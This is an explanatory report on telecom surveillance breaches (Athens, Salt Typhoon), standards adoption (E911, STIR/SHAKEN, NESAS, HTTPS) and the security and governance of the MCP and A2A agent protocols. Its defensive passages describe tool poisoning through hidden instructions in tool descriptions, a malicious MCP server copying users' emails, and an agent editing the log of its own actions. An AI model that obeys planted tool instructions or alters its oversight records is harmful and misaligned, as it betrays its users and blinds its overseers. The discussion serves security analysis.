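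Vodafone disabled the software within days, which almost certainly alerted the intruders before the police could trace their phones. That July it upgraded two of its three access servers and wiped their logs without keeping backups. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who was responsible or whether an insider had helped.

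In *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), the security researcher Steven Bellovin concluded that logging and process matter to everyone who designs or runs a system, because logs kept for other purposes may turn out to be the useful ones. The crucial evidence in this case came from a report of undelivered messages and from routine snapshots of the exchange's memory, which engineers mostly use for repairs.

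### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 the press revealed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into several large US telecoms companies. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) puts the number at at least eight. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) counts at least nine, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers targeted the phones of senior politicians, including Donald Trump, and US officials said the hackers could locate millions of people and record calls at will.

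The hackers also reached the systems that carriers use to answer law enforcement requests, according to early press reports quoted in *Arguing Against CALEA* (Schneier, 2025). The FBI confirmed in 2025 that the hackers had copied some information from wiretap systems.

It is less clear how much of the spying depended on those systems. Susan Landau, a security researcher, traces the attack directly to CALEA's interception mandate, according to JED (2025). But the FCC found that the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. CyberScoop reports that these included weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Both accounts could be right, since the hackers could have got in through an ordinary weakness and then moved on to the wiretap systems. However, anyone who controls enough of a carrier's network can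 also copy traffic without using its interception system, and the public accounts do not distinguish spying done through the wiretap systems from spying done without them.

The hackers may also still be in the networks. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*, which presents the criticisms of its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, says the carriers had not proved that the hackers were gone. In *Testimony by Laura Galante* (2025), the former intelligence official told Congress that the government had dissolved the board that reviewed major incidents of this kind. Engineers can therefore learn much less from Salt Typhoon than from Athens, where investigators reconstructed the intruders' software and outsiders could study the evidence.

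### The FCC's ruling and its repeal

CALEA requires carriers to ensure that any interception on their premises has legal authorisation. In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that this duty also requires them to secure their networks against intruders. It reasoned that a carrier cannot ensure that every interception is authorised if hackers can carry out their own.

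The ruling named practices that carriers would probably have to adopt to comply, such as changing default passwords, limiting access by role, using multifactor authentication and fixing known flaws. It applied them to the whole company, because a hacker can enter through an office computer or a supplier and move from there to the wiretap system. The FCC also proposed rules that would have required a much wider group, including broadcasters and satellite companies, to maintain cybersecurity plans.

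Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and on 20 November 2025 it did so by 2 votes to 1. Chairman Carr and Commissioner Trusty approved the repeal, and Commissioner Gomez dissented (FCC, 2025). The majority argued that Congress had required carriers to allow lawful wiretaps in one part of their networks, and that the FCC's earlier ruling had turned this into a duty to manage every part in a particular way. It also objected that the public had had no chance to comment. It preferred to work with the carriers, which had agreed to fix flaws faster, review access controls and share more information about threats.

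USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), issued with the other two associations, called the ruling "prescriptive and counterproductive" and said companies needed agility. Cantwell objected that the FCC was relying on collaboration with carriers that had failed to detect the hackers.

The majority's legal argument is plausible, because Congress wrote CALEA to preserve police access, and reading a general cybersecurity duty into it would extend it well beyond that purpose. Its practical argument is weaker. A company's need for agility is a poor reason to keep default passwords, and a tester can easily check whether the company has changed them. The carriers' commitments apply "where practical and commensurate with the risk", which gives a tester very little to check. The FCC's order notes that AT&T and Verizon say their practices align with NIST's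 voluntary cybersecurity framework, but Salt Typhoon got into both companies. Such a claim therefore guarantees little, though the breaches don't show that the framework is bad, since a company can claim to align with it without following it closely.

*Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill from September 2026 that would establish best practices and independent certification. Certification would add the outside check that the carriers' commitments lack, but companies could still decline to take part.

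In November 2026 the privacy group EPIC published a 2022 report on telecoms security that it had obtained through a lawsuit. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had commissioned the report and then withheld it for four years. The report warned of major weaknesses in SS7, an old signalling protocol that telephone networks still use to communicate with each other. Senator Ron Wyden, quoted by Gallagher, said that publication in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose mandatory standards and prevent the hacks. That may be too optimistic, because a former official said the hackers had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to get in. A law that fixed only SS7 would therefore have left open the route they used.

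### Security tests, 28 years later

3GPP is writing security tests for interception systems, extending its general security tests for network equipment. Its lawful interception group first saw a draft in July 2025, about 28 years after the US industry finished its first interception standard, J-STD-025, in 1997. The next agreed version is dated January 2026 (3GPP, 2026). By then the interception requirements had reached version 19.3.0, while the tests were at version 0.0.10 and had no formal approval.

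Some of the tests are clear and practical. In one, the tester starts an interception, has the target make calls, and then searches the network's ordinary logs for any sign of surveillance. The equipment passes if the target's entries look the same as everyone else's. In another, from a companion draft by 3GPP (2026), the tester tries to connect to a point of interception without encryption, and the attempt must fail.

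Much is still missing from the draft, including the text under its headings for unique credentials, logging failed logins, and mandatory alarms when someone disables a log. The alarm requirement would have been relevant in Athens, where the intruders could switch off an exchange's log along with the alarm that should have reported it.

So far, both drafts list only one interception requirement for testing, that unauthorised staff and software must not be able to detect an interception. This mainly protects police investigations. An annex lists 18 ways an attacker could compromise the system, including adding a target outside normal procedures and copying the full list of targets. The column for tests to expose them is blank, so there is still no test for what happened in Athens.

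As with CALEA's privacy duty, the delay probably has to do with who notices a fault, since people don't complain about a wiretap they don't know exists. In *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal*, the cryptographer Blaze (2007) remarked that interception interfaces seemed to get little technical scrutiny. Blaze and three colleagues had found basic weaknesses in landline wiretapping technology, many of which had been kept in newer standards for backward compatibility. Some could help a criminal evade a lawful wiretap, so poor security can harm the police as well.

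### Protecting the oversight channel

A system that can observe or command everything on a network is an especially valuable target, whether the network connects telephones or AI agents. Suppose a company runs 500 agents like the one that pays invoices, and its staff use a single console to read the agents' logs, approve large payments and stop agents that misbehave. An intruder who takes over the console can read every supplier's bank details, approve fraudulent payments or halt all the company's payments. A standard that requires such a console should therefore also require access control, logging and testing for the console itself.

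Least privilege should apply to staff as well as agents. An employee who can stop an agent may not need to read its logs. Someone who can approve payments should not also be able to change the list of approvers.

The log should be out of reach of anyone who controls the console. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest a separate monitoring computer with its own software, so that an intruder in the main system cannot alter the evidence. The same precaution would stop an agent from editing the record of its own actions. A company could also run the kind of audit that Vodafone could not, by comparing the payments its bank made with the approvals on record. Any large payment without an approval would need an explanation.

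Testers should also try to misuse the channel. Besides checking that a stop command works, they should send it from an account without permission and confirm that the system refuses it, records the attempt and alerts someone.

### Should governments require the capability at all?

Blaze and others think these precautions miss the larger problem, which is that the law requires a wiretap capability in every network. Blaze told the House Oversight Committee's *Salt Typhoon* (2025) hearing that CALEA's requirements had changed little in three decades, while the networks had changed radically and given attackers many more ways in. He said breaking into a wiretap system had become much like any other computer intrusion, so an attack like Salt Typhoon "was inevitable". Most of the customers exposed to this risk will never be investigated.

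In testimony quoted by Muffett, Blaze asks, at a minimum, for rigorous and continuing security tests, and for interception to be off by default where no wiretap is active. These specific recommendations do not go as far as repeal.

The Athens case supports the general argument, since the intruders used an interception function that Vodafone had not bought. Without it, they would have had to write their own code for copying calls. That would have been harder, though perhaps still possible, since they wrote the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code anyway. Athens also shows that turning interception off is not enough. Vodafone had no records that could have revealed the misuse, partly because it was not using the function. An unused capability needs to be absent from the equipment, or at least to trigger an alarm on a separate system when someone activates it.

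Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence for abolition, because the hackers could probably have done much of the same spying without CALEA. Carriers would still have had unpatched equipment and kept call records for billing. But an interception system also holds a list of the people the police are watching, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

Abolishing the legal duty would not end interception either. Canada mostly lacks such a duty, and its agencies have built a separate interception system for each company. Each system also needs protection, and a weakness in a custom system may get even less outside scrutiny than one in a published standard. On this evidence, Blaze's minimum is easier to defend than full abolition, and the security tests matter more than the default setting.

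The objection is weaker against a company's controls over its own agents. The company uses those controls regularly, so it has a reason to maintain them, and an agent without them could do serious damage by itself. The objection is much stronger against a rule that would give a government or a supplier one remote channel into every company's agents. As with CALEA, every company would then risk a break-in so that the authorities could have access in the few cases where they needed it.

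## How tests, certification and legal deadlines bring a standard into use

The FCC's rules on locating emergency callers set an accuracy target in metres and require independent tests. They are stricter than its wiretap rules, which did not require carriers to prove continually that their wiretaps worked. Other standards, such as those for caller authentication, security tests of network equipment, and website encryption, came into use with less help from regulators, or with a different kind of help.

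### Finding an emergency caller

When someone calls 911 from a mobile phone, the call centre has to work out where to send help. The FCC's 2015 rules required carriers to provide either coordinates accurate to within 50 metres horizontally or a "dispatchable location", meaning a street address with a flat, office or room number. Carriers had to do this for 40% of mobile 911 calls within two years, 50% within three, 70% within five and 80% within six. The rules built on an agreement that four large carriers had reached with two public safety organisations in 2014.

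A horizontal position is not enough to find someone in a tower block, so the FCC also wanted the caller's height. It did not yet know what accuracy was feasible, so it told the industry to set up an independently run test bed and propose a figure. In 80% of the test calls, one company's technology was accurate to within 1.8 metres and another's to within 4.8 metres, according to RCR Wireless' *What is Z-axis location information for wireless 911 calls?* CTIA, the carriers' trade association, proposed a target of 5 metres for 80% of calls. The test results gave the FCC evidence for a stricter target, and in 2019 it chose 3 metres, about the height of one storey, with deadlines of April 2021 for the 25 largest markets and April 2023 for the 50 largest. In 2020 the FCC rejected the carriers' requests to weaken the target and added a nationwide deadline of April 2025.

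The FCC left the technical method to the industry. The carriers had planned a national database of in-building beacons and Wi-Fi hotspots to work out a caller's address from nearby devices. They abandoned it in February 2020 because of problems with testing and too little participation by other companies. Most of the improvement came from Apple and Google, whose phones combine satellite signals, Wi-Fi measurements and sensor data. The FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025) reports that the share of 911 calls located this way rose from 17% in 2017 to 80% in 2022.

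Each technology has to go through the test bed in four settings (dense urban, urban, suburban and rural) and in the form the carrier will use. If it passes, the FCC presumes that a carrier using it on live calls complies, so carriers don't have to test every building they serve.

The pandemic delayed the tests, and in early 2021 AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon asked for more time. The FCC investigated them and reached settlements that June. Each company paid $100,000, a negligible sum for a national carrier, agreed to start sending whatever height information it had within a week, and got another year to meet the target. The FCC's acting chairwoman said six years was too long to wait and the settlements would bring height information to the whole country at once. Two other commissioners, who had learned of the agreement from a news release, called it "a bad deal for public safety" (Location Business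 News, *Rather Than Requiring Carriers to Certify This Year, FCC Kicks the Can*). DISH, a newer carrier, later paid the same sum for launching a 5G voice service in large markets without vertical location.

The three large carriers certified in June 2022 that they had met the target, but they had averaged the results from the four settings, weighted by where real 911 calls came from, which was mostly suburbs. Suppose a technology is accurate to 3 metres for 85% of suburban calls but only 60% of calls from dense city centres. If 90% of calls come from suburbs and the rest from city centres, the average is 82.5% and the technology passes, although it fails where height matters most. The industry's test standards allowed this method. The carriers also submitted the results confidentially, so outsiders could not check how the technology had performed in cities.

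Even an accurate height may not help a rescuer. The FCC required carriers to report a caller's height relative to an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's surface. If the caller is at 52 metres on this scale and the ground below is at 40, the caller is 12 metres up, or about four floors. Someone has to know the height of the ground to work this out. APCO, an association of public safety communications officials, told the FCC that few call centres had the resources even to explore doing so. As a result, call centres often could not use the heights that carriers reported in compliance with the rule.

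The requirement to provide an address was vaguer. Since January 2022, carriers have had to send a dispatchable location whenever technically feasible, but only a very small share of calls include one. APCO had asked for a minimum percentage, but the FCC had refused to set one.

In 2025 the FCC proposed requiring carriers to convert heights to metres above the ground, and requiring each technology to pass separately in each of the four settings. The proposal would also give public safety organisations access to the test data and let them challenge results. The FCC does not appear to have adopted final rules since comments closed in July 2025. In May 2026 it cleared T-Mobile to use Europe's Galileo satellites for 911 location, which may improve accuracy but does not change how compliance is measured.

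### Signing telephone calls

Fraudsters often falsify the number that appears on a recipient's phone. An IETF working group designed protocols that let telephone companies vouch for a caller's number. The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), a US standards body, and an industry group called the SIP Forum then specified how companies should use them. The protocols and specifications are together known as STIR/SHAKEN. In 2019 the TRACED Act directed the FCC to require STIR/SHAKEN on networks that use internet technology by 30 June 2021.

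The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how call authentication works. The company that puts a call onto the network creates a small record containing the caller's number, the company's name and one of three letters. "A" means that the company knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number, "B" that it knows only the customer, and "C" that it can confirm neither. The company signs the record with a secret key and sends it with the call. The recipient's company checks the signature with the matching public key, and can consider the letter when deciding whether to block the call or label it suspicious.

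To sign calls, a company needs a digital certificate from one of 11 approved authorities. An industry body, the Governance Authority, sets the conditions for getting and losing a certificate. Certificates expire, so companies must keep showing they are entitled to one. A company can pay a contractor to do the signing, but it must itself choose the letter and use its own certificate.

The receiving company can therefore test every call automatically. A valid signature proves who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signer chose the right letter.

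Older telephone networks cannot carry the message that contains the signature. A call that crosses one of these networks anywhere on its route loses its signature, even if the companies at both ends have met every requirement. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, suggests in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026) that this is why fewer calls were arriving signed although more companies had permission to sign.

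Coverage has improved since then. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) reports that 38.0% of the calls its customers received from other companies were signed. The share was 42.7% in March 2026, and *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts it at 54.8%, the highest TransNexus had recorded. Nearly half of these calls still arrived unsigned more than five years after the deadline.

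Signing rates vary widely around this average. TNS (2026), which sells call analysis, found that about 85% of traffic between the seven largest US carriers was signed in mid-2026, but only about 20% of other carriers' traffic was. In an earlier report, TNS (2026) attributed the gap to smaller carriers replacing old networks more slowly, and warned that robocallers hide among these carriers. The FCC has also granted extensions to companies that would face undue hardship. Two kinds were still in force in December 2025, according to its *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025).

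The effect on robocalls is harder to establish. TransNexus classed 3.2% of all calls in August 2026 as robocalls, compared with 1.6% of calls signed "A" and 7.8% of calls signed "C". The letters are therefore somewhat useful for identifying robocalls. But the ten companies whose signed calls had the highest share of robocalls gave an "A" to 71% of the calls they signed. Some of these companies may be signing dishonestly, while others may be following the rules, since a robocaller can obtain a real number and call from it without spoofing.

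Robocalls continued. The call-blocking company YouMail counted an average of 14.2 per person a month in early 2025, a figure the FCC cited that year. There might have been more without STIR/SHAKEN, which also helps investigators trace illegal calls to their source. But Congress wanted fewer illegal calls, and a higher share of signed calls does not by itself show that their number fell.

Removing bad companies has been difficult too. Telephone companies may accept calls only from companies listed in an FCC database. After the FCC removed many companies from the database, the Governance Authority reviewed whether they should also lose the ability to sign calls. STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) says the review identified only 52 candidates and the authority removed only a few. One complication was that a company might let one registration lapse while keeping another under the name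 of an affiliate or owner.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed to write the criteria for each letter into its rules, end the remaining extensions and strengthen oversight of the companies that sign. It also wants companies to investigate more thoroughly whose calls they carry. These proposals address whether companies sign honestly, which the original deadline did little to address.

### Testing network equipment

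Makers of mobile network equipment can have their products tested against a common set of security requirements under the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, runs the scheme, and 3GPP writes the tests. The scheme aims to provide a security baseline that every operator can recognise, so that manufacturers do not have to repeat similar tests for each customer.

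3GPP lists about 30 test specifications, including recent ones for interception systems. One is a general catalogue, and most of the others each cover a particular product, such as a 5G base station or the function that registers phones. The general tests include scanning a product for open network ports and known flaws, and sending it malformed messages to see whether it fails. 3GPP has also written tests for network functions that run as software on ordinary servers, and has a study on products built from containers, which are small, separately packaged pieces of software. Test writers have to keep up with changes in both how products are built and what they do.

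Under NESAS, auditors examine how the manufacturer develops and maintains its products, including how it handles reported flaws. An accredited laboratory then runs the 3GPP tests on a specific product. The manufacturer commissions the audit and the tests, and can show the results to operators. The scheme is voluntary and sets no deadline, so its influence depends on whether operators or governments ask for a passing result before they buy or approve equipment.

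Passing a laboratory test is good evidence that a product had certain protections when it was tested, but much weaker evidence that a network in service is protected. A laboratory can confirm that a base station detects altered data when integrity protection is on, but the operator may then leave integrity protection off, as all three Chinese operators in the 2022 study did. It may also keep a default password, delay a security update or connect the product to older equipment with known flaws. The Salt Typhoon hackers got into US carriers through such weaknesses.

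A laboratory tests one version of the software, but the manufacturer may release several more before the next evaluation. The audit of the manufacturer's development process is meant to give some confidence in these untested versions. This is a reasonable compromise, because repeating every test for every update would discourage manufacturers from fixing flaws quickly. But it means the operator relies partly on the manufacturer's development practices rather than on a test of the software it is running.

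NESAS also has no measure of use comparable to the share of calls that arrive signed. Its results cover products, so a country could buy only equipment that had passed and still not know how many of its networks had their protections switched on. Finding out would require inspecting the operators' settings or testing the live networks, as the researchers who studied 5G did.

### Encrypting the web

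HTTPS uses TLS to protect the connection between a browser and a website. The browser company Netscape developed the underlying encryption in the 1990s. The IETF adopted it as TLS in 1999 and standardised HTTPS the following year. To use HTTPS, a website needs a certificate confirming that it controls its domain name. The browser checks the certificate on every visit, so anyone can easily see whether a site uses HTTPS.

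For years, websites faced no general deadline for adopting HTTPS. Payment card rules required encryption for financial transactions, and HTTPS stayed largely confined to them. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default, and most smaller ones did not support it at all, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Certificates were expensive and hard to install, even for experts. Going without encryption did a site little direct harm, because its visitors bore most of the risk.

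Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with finally making HTTPS widespread. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, made certificates free and automated much of the work. Browsers began to warn people when a connection was not secure. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

The changes came within a few years of each other, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The federal mandate probably contributed least to the total, since it covered only government sites, and half of the popular government sites were still unencrypted by default after its deadline. It may still have helped, for instance by showing that large organisations could make the switch. Free certificates removed most of the cost, and the warnings gave site owners a reason to switch, because an insecure site now risked losing visitors.

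A website that uses HTTPS can still be fraudulent. A fraudster who registers a domain name resembling a bank's can get a valid certificate for it, and HTTPS will then protect the victim's password on its way to the fraudster. As with an "A" on a phone call, the check works as designed, but people may take it to mean more than it does.

### What moved adoption

| Case | Target | Legal deadline | Cheap tool or changed default | Result |
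|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-call height | Within 3 metres for 80% of calls | 2021, extended to 2022 | Location software built into phones | Carriers certified in 2022, but call centres often cannot use the heights |
| STIR/SHAKEN | A signature on each call | 2021, with extensions | None that works across older networks | 54.8% of calls signed on arrival in August 2026 |
| NESAS | A product passes listed tests | None in the scheme | None | Results for products, not for live networks |
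| HTTPS | An encrypted connection | End of 2016, US federal sites only | Free certificates and browser warnings | Widespread use |

Deadlines worked best where the technology was already available. The largest carriers had modern networks and now sign most of the calls they exchange. Smaller carriers would have to replace equipment first, but the TRACED Act's deadline applied only to networks that could carry a signature. The law therefore left out the networks where replacement was most expensive and gave their owners little reason to hurry. With emergency calls, the carriers missed the first deadline but certified soon after the second. The penalties were tiny, so the FCC's refusal to relax the target probably mattered more.

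Cheap tools and new defaults seem to have done at least as much as law to bring standards into use. They also worked quickly because only a few companies had to act. A handful of browser makers changed the incentives for millions of websites, and two companies put better location software into most American phones. The carriers' own database needed many organisations to cooperate, and it failed.

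The slow adoption of other internet standards supports this explanation. Bucknall and colleagues report that IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, serves only about half of users 28 years after it was standardised. Adoption of DNSSEC, which protects the directory of website names from forgery, is still below 10% about two decades after its introduction. Both work technically, but early adopters gain little until others follow, and browsers show no warning when a site lacks either one.

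The drawback of relying on defaults is that the companies that control them can choose not to act, or can change them again for commercial reasons, without outside agreement. A legal deadline gives the public more say, even if it takes longer to have an effect.

The FCC needed a measurable target to enforce its emergency-call rules. It could investigate carriers that missed a figure, but had much weaker grounds to act when they only had to send an address if feasible. Carriers are also tempted to meet a measurable target in the cheapest way, as the averaging of suburban and city results shows. The FCC's proposed remedy is sensible because it would make carriers pass where failure does the most harm, and would let the people who depend on the information see the results.

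Measuring the harm itself would be better still, such as how long rescuers take to find a caller or how much money people lose to fraudulent calls. But a carrier does not control how a call centre uses its data, and it would reasonably object to a penalty for somebody else's mistake. Regulators therefore tend to measure something the carrier does control, and they need to check from time to time whether it is still closely related to the harm.

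If a standard for the agent that pays invoices counted the share of large payments that a person had approved, a busy manager could reach 100% by accepting every request without reading it. A tester could instead slip some false invoices into the queue and count how many the manager rejected. That would cost more than reading a log, but it would show whether the approval step was catching bad payments.

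## The protocols AI agents already use and who controls them

Companies have connected agents to their payment systems and databases without waiting for formal standards. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. What MCP requires, recommends or leaves out therefore already affects how well people can oversee agents.

### What happens in a tool call

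In MCP, a client is the part of an application that connects its agent to tools, and a server is a program that offers those tools. If the bank in the invoice example runs an MCP server, a payment takes four steps:

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it accepts. A tool called `send_payment` might need a payee and an amount.
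2. The client passes the descriptions to the model, which reads them alongside the invoice and chooses a tool.
3. The client sends the server a request that names the tool and gives the inputs, in this case €8,000 and the supplier's account.
4. The server makes the payment and returns a result, or an error that the model can use to correct the request and try again.

The model chooses the tool, but the client sends the request and the server carries it out, so ordinary software on either side can block it. The server's developer writes the tool descriptions that the model reads, so a malicious developer can hide instructions in them, an attack known as tool poisoning.

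Since July 2026, a server has also had a new way to pause a call and ask a question. It returns a result marked "input required", and the client repeats the request with the answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, the database company Supabase says it wants to use this to check with users before a query deletes data. A bank could ask users to confirm a large payment in the same way. However, the client sends the answer, and nothing in the reply proves that a person gave it.

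Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can read the card and delegate a task "without a human brokering the handoff" (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). The invoice agent might ask a supplier's agent to explain a charge that does not match the purchase order. The first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed cards, which let an agent verify who published a card but not whether its description is accurate.

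Delegation makes oversight harder because an agent has to pass on the approval along with the task. If an employee allows one agent to spend €8,000 and that agent delegates to two others, someone has to make sure that they do not spend €8,000 each. Google Cloud and PayPal are developing a separate protocol for authorising payments between agents that use A2A.

Both protocols have spread quickly. OpenAI began supporting MCP in March 2025, four months after its release. By July 2026 developers were downloading its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries for building clients and servers, more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). That was four times the monthly figure at the start of the year. Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems fetch the same library repeatedly. More than 150 organisations supported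 A2A by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).

### Adding authorisation later

MCP's maintainers first added optional authorisation, based on OAuth, in March 2025. Before a client can get a token, the service that issues tokens must be able to identify the client. For this, the maintainers chose Dynamic Client Registration, an existing IETF protocol that lets a client register automatically when it first connects to a server.

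Automatic registration suited a protocol in which any client might connect to any server, but many server developers lacked the expertise to implement it safely. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues that examined working MCP servers with authorisation and found a flaw in how 96.6% of them handled registration. Some of the flaws let an attacker intercept the codes that a client exchanges for a token. The figure excludes servers without authorisation, so it does not measure how many servers were open to anyone.

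In November 2025 the maintainers switched to a method in which a client publishes a short document about itself at a web address and uses that address as its identifier, so the server's developer no longer needs to run a registration service. The old method stayed as a fallback for systems that did not support the new one. The maintainers deprecated it in July 2026, so new products should not adopt it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest date for a version without it, 20 months after its replacement arrived.

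This is still much faster than the phone industry's removal of the broken A5/2 cipher. But the MCP episode shows how quickly a young protocol can accumulate outdated systems to support. The replacement came only eight months after the original method, and by then enough systems used the original that the maintainers did not want to cut them off.

### Who has to ask the user

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification states as a principle that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". It directs this principle at application developers, because a message format cannot make an application ask its users for consent. Bucknall and colleagues object that this approach leaves developers and users to deal with the risks.

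They give an example in which consent would have helped little. An unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark behaved normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outsider. A user who had agreed to the first version had no obvious reason to look again. Code scanning in MCP's official registry, a public catalogue of servers, might have caught a change like this, but the registry's developers had put off scanning until a later version of the registry.

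In April 2026, the security firm OX Security reported that MCP's official SDKs start servers on the user's own computer using commands from an application's settings, without checking those commands. One proposed fix was to let applications start only verified servers. Anthropic replied that MCP is designed for trusted settings, so protecting them is the application developer's job.

Anthropic had a reasonable argument, since the application's developer knows best where the settings come from. The fix would also have stopped existing local servers from starting until their developers supplied new files. But a change to the SDKs would have reached everyone who built on them, whereas Anthropic's answer depends on thousands of developers adding their own protection. The registration flaws suggest that many will get it wrong. The fix will also become harder to make as the number of servers grows.

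The Model Context Protocol can require user consent where it is clear when to ask for it. A proposal on one-click installation requires a client to show the user the full, exact command before it installs a local server. The code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had such consent dialogs. A tester could check compliance in a minute by installing a server and seeing whether the dialog appears.

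### What the current version requires

MCP uses "must", "should" and "may" much as the IETF does. The table draws on Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 version. For authorisation, it draws on the protocol's working draft of November 2026.

| What the software does | Who does it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Validates inputs, controls access and limits the rate of calls | Server | Must |
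| Distrusts a server's own labels for its tools, unless it trusts the server | Client | Must |
| Lets a person refuse a tool call | Application | Should |
| Asks the user to confirm sensitive operations | Client | Should |
| Shows the user the inputs before sending them | Client | Should |
| Logs tool use for audit | Client | Should |
| Uses MCP's authorisation | Both | Optional |
| Rejects tokens meant for another server | Server | Must, if it uses authorisation |

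Every item that would let a person observe, approve or refuse an action is only a recommendation. An invoice agent could pay every bill without asking anyone, keep no log, and still conform. Some of the mandatory items are also hard to test. For example, servers must "implement proper access controls", but two testers could easily disagree about what is proper, and ISO/IEC's drafting rules would exclude the phrase.

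If every call required approval, an employee using an agent to compare suppliers might have to confirm hundreds of harmless searches and would soon stop reading the requests. A rule limited to tools that move money or delete data would avoid this, but the client needs a way to identify those tools. Servers can label their tools as read-only or destructive, but a malicious server can mislabel its tools, so the company would have to keep its own list.

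The recommendation to keep a log does not specify what an entry should contain. In July the maintainers also deprecated Logging, a feature servers used to send diagnostic messages to clients, and pointed developers to OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring software. The change matters little for oversight because the feature was never an audit record. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes a more useful addition, a convention for sending a tracking code with each request so that an investigator can match entries in the client's log to entries in the server's.

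The July version also makes it easier for a company to enforce its own rules. Requests sent over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header, a label that network equipment can read without opening the message. A server can also mark an input, such as the amount, for the client to copy into a header. The company could put a gateway between its agents and the bank and have it hold any `send_payment` request above €5,000. This would work even if the agent's developer had ignored every "should" in the specification. But calls to a server running on the same computer as the agent would not pass through the gateway.

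Authorisation requirements may become stricter. Currently, a service that issues tokens "should" identify itself in its responses, so that clients do not confuse one service with another. The maintainers expect to change this to "must" in a future version and have asked developers to prepare, but they have not given a date. Without one, the feature could stay optional for a long time, as happened with concealed subscriber identities at 3GPP.

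### Who controls MCP

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (2025), part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. The Agentic AI Foundation has also hosted A2A since August 2026.

The Agentic AI Foundation's top tier, platinum, consists of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each pays at least $350,000 a year and appoints one member of the governing board and one member of the technical committee. The charter limits the tier to eight companies, so the foundation lists it as unavailable. The foundation had 305 members by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Gold members, which include the Royal Bank of Canada, pay at least $200,000 and together elect one board member, while the remaining members have no seat.

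Anthropic, Block and OpenAI contributed the original projects, and for the organization's first three years each can veto changes to its charter or an increase in the number of platinum members.

The board controls the Foundation's budget and helps decide which projects the Foundation accepts, while MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the protocol. Two lead maintainers hold their positions for life. Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, they can veto any decision and appoint or remove the six core maintainers, who vote on proposals. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to these rules, but a Linux Foundation company and two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve them.

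The rules reserve no places for companies, and members hold their places as individuals. Bucknall and colleagues found that, in practice, every lead and core maintainer worked for one of the eight platinum members. Nick Cooper of OpenAI, for example, is a core maintainer and also sits on the Agentic AI Foundation's board, according to its *Governing Board* page.

Lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are appointed for life but can step down, as Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its two inventors, has done. The contributor rules also allow the project to revoke a role for misconduct or long inactivity after "appropriate review", but they do not specify who would review a lead maintainer.

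The IETF works very differently, as the table shows.

| | IETF | MCP and its Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can propose a change | Anyone | Anyone can suggest one, but only established contributors can submit text to the specification's repository |
| Who chooses the leaders | Mostly a committee of ten contributors drawn at random | Lead maintainers choose core maintainers, and platinum members appoint almost all of the board |
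| Length of service | Mostly two-year terms | For life for lead maintainers, with no fixed term for core maintainers |
| How participants can remove a leader | Twenty eligible participants petition, and a randomly drawn committee decides by a three-quarters majority | No procedure open to ordinary contributors |

### Speed and accountability

MCP's structure has allowed it to change quickly. The July 2026 version was the fifth in 20 months, while 3GPP completes about one release in that time. The maintainers had SDKs for four programming languages ready on the day of publication. They also score SDKs against conformance tests, and the project reports that the Ruby SDK passes all of them. These tests cover the SDKs and do not show whether a finished application asks its user before paying a bill. Even so, MCP already has conformance tests, while 3GPP is still drafting security tests for interception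 systems decades after the first interception standard.

A small group could also strengthen oversight quickly. The lead and core maintainers could require confirmation for payments in the next version without persuading hundreds of companies. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated control might benefit security, or even be necessary for it.

Bucknall and colleagues object that outsiders can do little if the maintainers favour their employers' products or turn down a security feature that would cost their employers money. They do not accuse anyone of doing this, but they argue that a protocol whose backers call it critical infrastructure should not depend on the goodwill of a few companies.

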